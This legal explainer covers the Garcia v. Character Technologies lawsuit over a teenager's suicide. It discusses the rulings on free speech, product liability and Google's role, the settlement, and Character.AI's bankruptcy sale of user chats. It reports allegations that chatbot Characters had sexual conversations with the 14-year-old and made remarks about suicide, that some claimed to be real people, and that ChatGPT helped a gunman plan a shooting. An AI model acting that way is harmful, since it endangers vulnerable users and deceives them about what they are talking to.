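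Eugene Volokh of the Hoover Institution, a Stanford research center, made the same point to Bloomberg Government, using *Romeo and Juliet* as an example. The play romanticizes teenage suicide, but he did not think a jury should decide whether that was unreasonable, since only a tiny fraction of any audience acts on such material. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) likewise urges courts to acknowledge the tragedy without giving up First Amendment principles.

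Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, answered that speech is not always protected. It can be incitement, a threat or sexual exploitation, and some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Volokh's example also fits a chatbot poorly, because Shakespeare wrote for the public and a Character wrote to one boy who, by Garcia's account, had told it about his suicidal thoughts. That difference might not have defeated the defense, but a court would have had to address it.

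### What the order did not decide

Conway refused to accept the First Amendment defense at the start of the case, but she did not rule it out, and the defendants could have raised it again once there was evidence. Many readers took her order to mean that chatbots have no First Amendment protection. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), a law firm's note, gives this reading in its title, and Garcia's own lawyers listed "The outputs are not protected speech" among the order's takeaways. The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots* (2025) has a similar headline, but its opening sentence adds "at least for now", which is closer to the truth.

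The headlines also misdescribed the argument, which was about the rights of people and companies. Nobody had claimed that a chatbot has rights of its own. Conway may have encouraged the mistake with a footnote saying that a chatbot is not a "person" under the Bill of Rights. Goldman called the footnote a strawman.

Conway's order did not discuss Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for users' posts, though the order is also commonly mistaken for a ruling on that law. According to Bloomberg Government, no defendant had invoked Section 230 in the chatbot cases as of October 2025.

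### The failed appeal and the courts since

Character Technologies asked Conway for permission to appeal the denial of its motion to dismiss without waiting for the evidence. A defendant in federal court usually cannot appeal such a denial until the case is over. But as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, a judge can permit an earlier appeal on a controlling and debatable question of law if the answer might significantly speed up the case. FIRE's June brief supported the company's request, as did *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), from two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

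Mealey's *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025) reported on 8 July that Conway had denied all four requests to file these briefs, finding them unhelpful. A week later, MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reported that she had refused an immediate appeal because the case would go forward even if the appeals court reversed her, and because that court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations to review the ruling.

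The judge's first reason contradicted FIRE, which had said that a ruling for the company might end the case. It suggests that she expected some of Garcia's claims, perhaps those about the app's design, to survive even if the output was speech. She never ruled on that, and the case settled before she or an appeals court could return to the question.

Her order is still published, and other judges may cite it but need not follow it. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review found that courts had still given no definitive guidance on whether LLM output is speech.

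The nearest rulings concern social media. In August 2026 a California federal judge refused to block a state law that bars platforms from showing children algorithmic feeds without a parent's consent. The judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), apparently about the same decision, complains in the rest of its title that recommending speech "isn't" protected.

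The ruling is consistent with another doubt Barrett raised in *Moody*, about whether the First Amendment protects feed algorithms that only show people what they will probably like. It does not settle whether a chatbot's replies are protected, because a feed arranges posts that people have already written.

A Florida federal court may have to address whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. A widow whose husband was killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). By October 2026 she was also fighting a First Amendment defense (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).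 The judge could accept OpenAI's argument about duty and never rule on the speech question.

Other courts may decide first whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states share lawyers and large parts of their complaints but filed separately. If OpenAI raises the First Amendment, the judges could reach different conclusions.

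## Product liability, Google's role and how the case ended

Besides invoking free speech, all the defendants argued that Character.AI is a service, so strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, does not apply to it. Futurism explained that technology companies generally prefer to see what they sell as a service, like electricity, rather than a product, like a car or a frying pan. However, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, counts electricity as a product when its distribution and use are enough like those of physical goods.

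### The line between the app and its words

The rule Florida follows gives examples of products, including a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term. In her order for the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Judge Conway therefore looked at how other courts had treated games and software.

Courts generally agree that ideas and words are not products. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and her product claim failed because the harm came from the game's expressive ideas. Courts have split over whether online platforms are products. The nearest Florida case was *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the company's app had distracted the driver. A state trial court held that the app was a product because the complaint concerned the app itself,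 not any idea it conveyed.

Conway took the same approach. She held that Character.AI is a product when a claim arises from defects in the app, but not when it arises from "ideas or expressions within the app". She found both kinds of claim in Garcia's complaint. To test how she sorted them, the last column below shows whether each allegation depends on what a Character wrote.

| Allegation | Conway's category | Depends on a Character's words? |
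|---|---|---|
| The app did not confirm users' ages | Design | No |
| It had no reporting mechanism | Design | No |
| Users could not exclude indecent content | Design | Partly, since a filter has to judge words |
| Characters had human mannerisms | Design | Mostly |
| Characters had sexual conversations with Sewell | Content | Yes |
| Characters made remarks about suicide | Content | Yes |

The mannerisms are hard to classify as either product design or expression. If a Character answers a question about the date with "Uhm, it's Tuesday", removing the "Uhm" wouldn't change the answer, so the filler looks like a feature the company could switch off throughout the app. But a novelist who makes a nervous character stammer is choosing words to express something. Conway wrote in the order that speech communicates ideas, and a few pages later quoted Garcia's allegation that Characters stutter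 "to convey nervousness".

Other humanlike features are easier to classify. The ellipsis that imitates typing is part of the interface, not text written by a Character. A Character's claim to be a real person is a statement that can be true or false. Conway did not say how to separate these two kinds of feature.

The judge gave a reason for letting the product claims proceed even though the harm may have come from Sewell's conversations. Those conversations, she wrote, were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". This reasoning works well for the missing age check, because an app that turned away a 14-year-old would have kept him from all the replies. Read broadly, though, it would turn any complaint about a chatbot's words into a complaint about design, since every reply comes from a system that somebody designed.

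Law professor Eric Goldman called the distinction "completely nonsensical" on his blog. He argued that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are themselves a developer's expression. His argument is persuasive about mannerisms but less so about age checks, which a lawyer can describe without quoting any of the chatbot's replies. Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require one. That argument was weaker by September 2025, when the IAPP noted that state age-verification laws had survived legal challenges.

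At trial, a jury would have had to separate harm caused by the app's design from harm caused by what the Characters wrote. Conway's order gives little guidance on how to do that.

### The duty of care

The negligence claims depended on the defendants owing Sewell a legal duty. Under Florida law, a defendant who takes custody of someone, as a hospital does with a patient, can have a duty to prevent that person's suicide. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of Sewell, and she cited no authority for treating control over an app as equivalent.

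Conway found a duty on another ground. Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, if they can control that risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers, and Conway reasoned that they created such a risk by releasing the app to the public. She did not consider Google separately here, although Google maintained that it had never distributed the app.

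The defendants also challenged the failure-to-warn claims, arguing that Garcia had not alleged any habit of reading warnings or monitoring Sewell's technology. Conway knew of no authority that required such allegations. She accepted Garcia's allegation that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. Goldman asked whether Garcia would ever have seen a warning, since Sewell was the one using the app.

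### Google's links to the company, as alleged

Garcia's case against Google began with LaMDA, the model Shazeer and De Freitas worked on there. By her account, they asked to release it publicly in 2021 and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to an LLM's text, because people tend to assume that someone meant the words they read. Google nevertheless encouraged the two men to stay and keep developing the technology.

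Garcia alleged that Character.AI's founders began work on the start-up while still at Google, and that the model behind it "was invented and initially built" there. They left Google in November 2021. In May 2023 the start-up made a deal for Google's cloud services, including the specialized processors that ran its LLM. Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.

On 2 August 2024, five months after Sewell's death, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive license to its LLM. Google rehired both founders and several key employees, and withdrew the note. Garcia argued that the founders had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules while protecting its brand, then returned and left "a shell of a company" behind. Shazeer has since moved to OpenAI, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars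 Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

Google denied responsibility. In its motion to dismiss, it argued that it was only an investor and service provider and had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. It also argued that Garcia's complaint did not allege that the app contained any proprietary Google component.

### Google as the maker of a component

Under Florida law, a company that supplies a part for a product can be liable if the part is defective and causes the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participates in building the part into the product, but the plaintiff must then show that this integration made the product defective and that the defect caused the harm.

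Garcia first had to show that Google had supplied a component. Conway said it would not be enough that Character Technologies used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. She cited a pharmaceutical case in which a court held that drug companies had not supplied a component to a generic manufacturer merely because it copied their label. But Google would be a supplier if, as Garcia also alleged, it contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and Character Technologies developed the app "on Google's architecture".

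Conway relied on the cloud deal in assessing Google's participation. Garcia alleged that Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without Google's processors. Conway contrasted this with a case in which designing car seats with the carmaker did not amount to substantial participation. Garcia argued that the LLM was defective because its humanlike manner led Sewell to read too much into its replies.

The allegation about the processors fits the dates poorly. By the time of the May 2023 deal, Character.AI had been open to the public for about eight months, and Sewell had been using it for several weeks. Garcia would have needed evidence of how the app ran before the deal and what changed afterward. Running a finished model on rented processors is also different from helping to build the model into an app. Her claim that Google contributed the underlying model was legally stronger but harder to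 prove from outside the two companies. She made part of it "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff suspects but cannot yet show.

Goldman feared that the ruling could make any developer strictly liable if it lets other companies build on its LLM. Such developers might then stop sharing their models, leaving fewer companies in the industry. The rule is narrower than that, because supplying a component that isn't defective does not create liability. However, if a humanlike manner is itself a defect, many LLMs have it, and their developers could be liable even if they didn't help build the apps that use them.

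### Google as aider and abettor

Garcia's other theory was that Google aided and abetted wrongdoing by Character Technologies. She had to prove that the wrongdoing occurred, that Google knew about it, and that Google substantially helped commit it, but not that Google had supplied a part. Google argued that nobody can aid and abet a product liability violation, because strict liability doesn't depend on knowledge. Conway rejected this, reasoning that Garcia could still try to prove that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

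A defendant must have actual knowledge and is not liable for carelessly or recklessly missing the warning signs, but a plaintiff can prove knowledge by circumstantial evidence. Conway compared the case with *Perlman v. Wells Fargo*, in which an appeals court allowed a claim that the bank knew about a customer's Ponzi scheme. The bank's fraud investigator had examined the customer's accounts and quickly found unusual activity. Garcia alleged that internal Google reports had revealed LaMDA's defects and that several employees had studied the dangers of its models. Conway thought this could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was defective.

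Google's knowledge of LaMDA's risks does not establish that it knew what another company's app was doing to teenagers two years later. Wells Fargo had examined the wrongdoer's own accounts, whereas Google's employees had examined Google's own model, and the concerns quoted in Conway's order predate Character.AI's release. Goldman added that Google might have believed that it or Character Technologies had since dealt with the problem.

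Garcia's best answer would have been evidence that the two models were nearly identical, or that Google had examined Character.AI before the cloud deal. Anything Google learned after Sewell's death while negotiating the 2024 license would have helped her less.

To argue that it had not given substantial help, Google could point to *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Twitter had not aided the terrorist group ISIS by letting it use a platform that was open to everyone and treated its posts like any others. Conway distinguished Google's services, which by Garcia's account were available only to highly sophisticated customers and tailored to Character Technologies' needs. Garcia also stressed the amount and duration of Google's help and the close relationship between the two companies. Evidence about the contract could have weakened her claim, since routine business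 services do not count as substantial help even when the customer is large.

### The claims and defendants that dropped out

Conway dismissed the emotional distress claim without leave to amend, so Garcia could not revise and refile it. Conway also dismissed Alphabet from the case at Garcia's request, without prejudice, which left Garcia free to sue the company later.

Whether Garcia could sue the founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, in Florida remained unresolved. She conceded that the usual grounds for suing an out-of-state defendant there did not apply to them, and relied instead on an exception for owners who are a company's "alter ego". She had to show that they not only owned and controlled Character Technologies but dominated it so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used the corporate form for an improper purpose, and that this caused the injury.

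Garcia's complaint never used the phrase "alter ego", and the founders said they had not realized she was making that argument, so their sworn statements did not dispute it. Conway found just enough in the complaint to keep them in the case, gave Garcia time to gather evidence on the argument, and let the founders renew their objection after 90 days. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project announced that the founders "were subject to the Court's jurisdiction", which overstates what Conway decided.

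Both founders renewed their jurisdiction objection that August, according to Mealey's *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025). In December, Garcia was still arguing that one of them had essentially controlled the company, according to the case timeline in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The timeline lists no ruling on the renewed objection before the case settled the next month.

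### The settlement

On 7 January 2026, a filing in the Florida court announced "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims", as quoted by Dawn. Duffy reported for CNN, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, that the agreement covered Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available.

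Conway dismissed the case the same day, according to Legal Newsline. The parties had 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. In February an Orlando law firm asked the court for a share of the lawyers' fees, complaining that it had not been kept informed about the deal. The firm wanted contingency fees, which lawyers take out of what a client recovers, so the settlement probably included money. Law360 still described the settlement as "pending" on 24 February. Later press reports treat the case as settled, though no filing confirming the final agreement appears to be public.

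About a week after the announcement, Character Technologies and Garcia's lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety. Garcia had dismissed the company's earlier changes as inadequate. Because the statement was negotiated, it is poor evidence that she had changed her mind.

The settlement left undecided the central question of whether the app caused Sewell's death. No jury heard evidence on it or weighed the app's role against his other difficulties. No one ruled on whether the design was defective, whether Google had supplied the model, or what Google knew. The dispute over Sewell's last messages also ended without a public ruling on what they showed.

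The Kentucky Attorney General brought a separate enforcement suit against Character Technologies and both founders, alleging unfair, deceptive and dangerous practices. Several states had begun investigating the company after a 2024 wrongful death suit, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The suit it describes matches Garcia's.

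### The bankruptcy and the sale of users' chats

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts or sells its assets. Character Technologies owed more than $50 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company blamed high development costs. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) also cited "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". By the company's own account, then, lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy, but these statements don't show how much of the damage came from Garcia's.

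The company planned to sell the app with its users' accounts and chats, arguing that its privacy policy allowed this. The US Trustee (the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies), 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court. On 30 October the judge declined to require one but encouraged the company to consider it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft sale contract then left out all nine conditions the states had set.

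On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, incorporated in Delaware the day before. The bidder offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on certain liabilities. The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

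Forty-two attorneys general filed an objection on 23 November. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the proposed sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats covered subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and each was linked to the user's profile and IP address. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or honor deletion requests, and it could resell the data. The attorneys general noted the policy's promise to users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

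They asked the court to reject the terms or, at a minimum, to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. After the auction, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million and that the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or associated data, which met part of the request. The announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), said this was not a sale to a data buyer, because adults' information would move with the app so that they could keep using their accounts. Disney won a separate license to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million.

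The exclusion may be narrower than what the states wanted. In a filing quoted in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026), the states objected to selling users' chats "created when they were minors". In its statement, the company promises only to hold back the accounts of "under-18 users", which may not cover someone who used the app at 16 in 2023 and is now an adult. The exclusion also depends on the company knowing which users are under 18.

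The winning bid included $24.7 million in cash, and states were still opposing the sale in early December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Both sales need the bankruptcy court's approval. The court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete the sales around 31 December.
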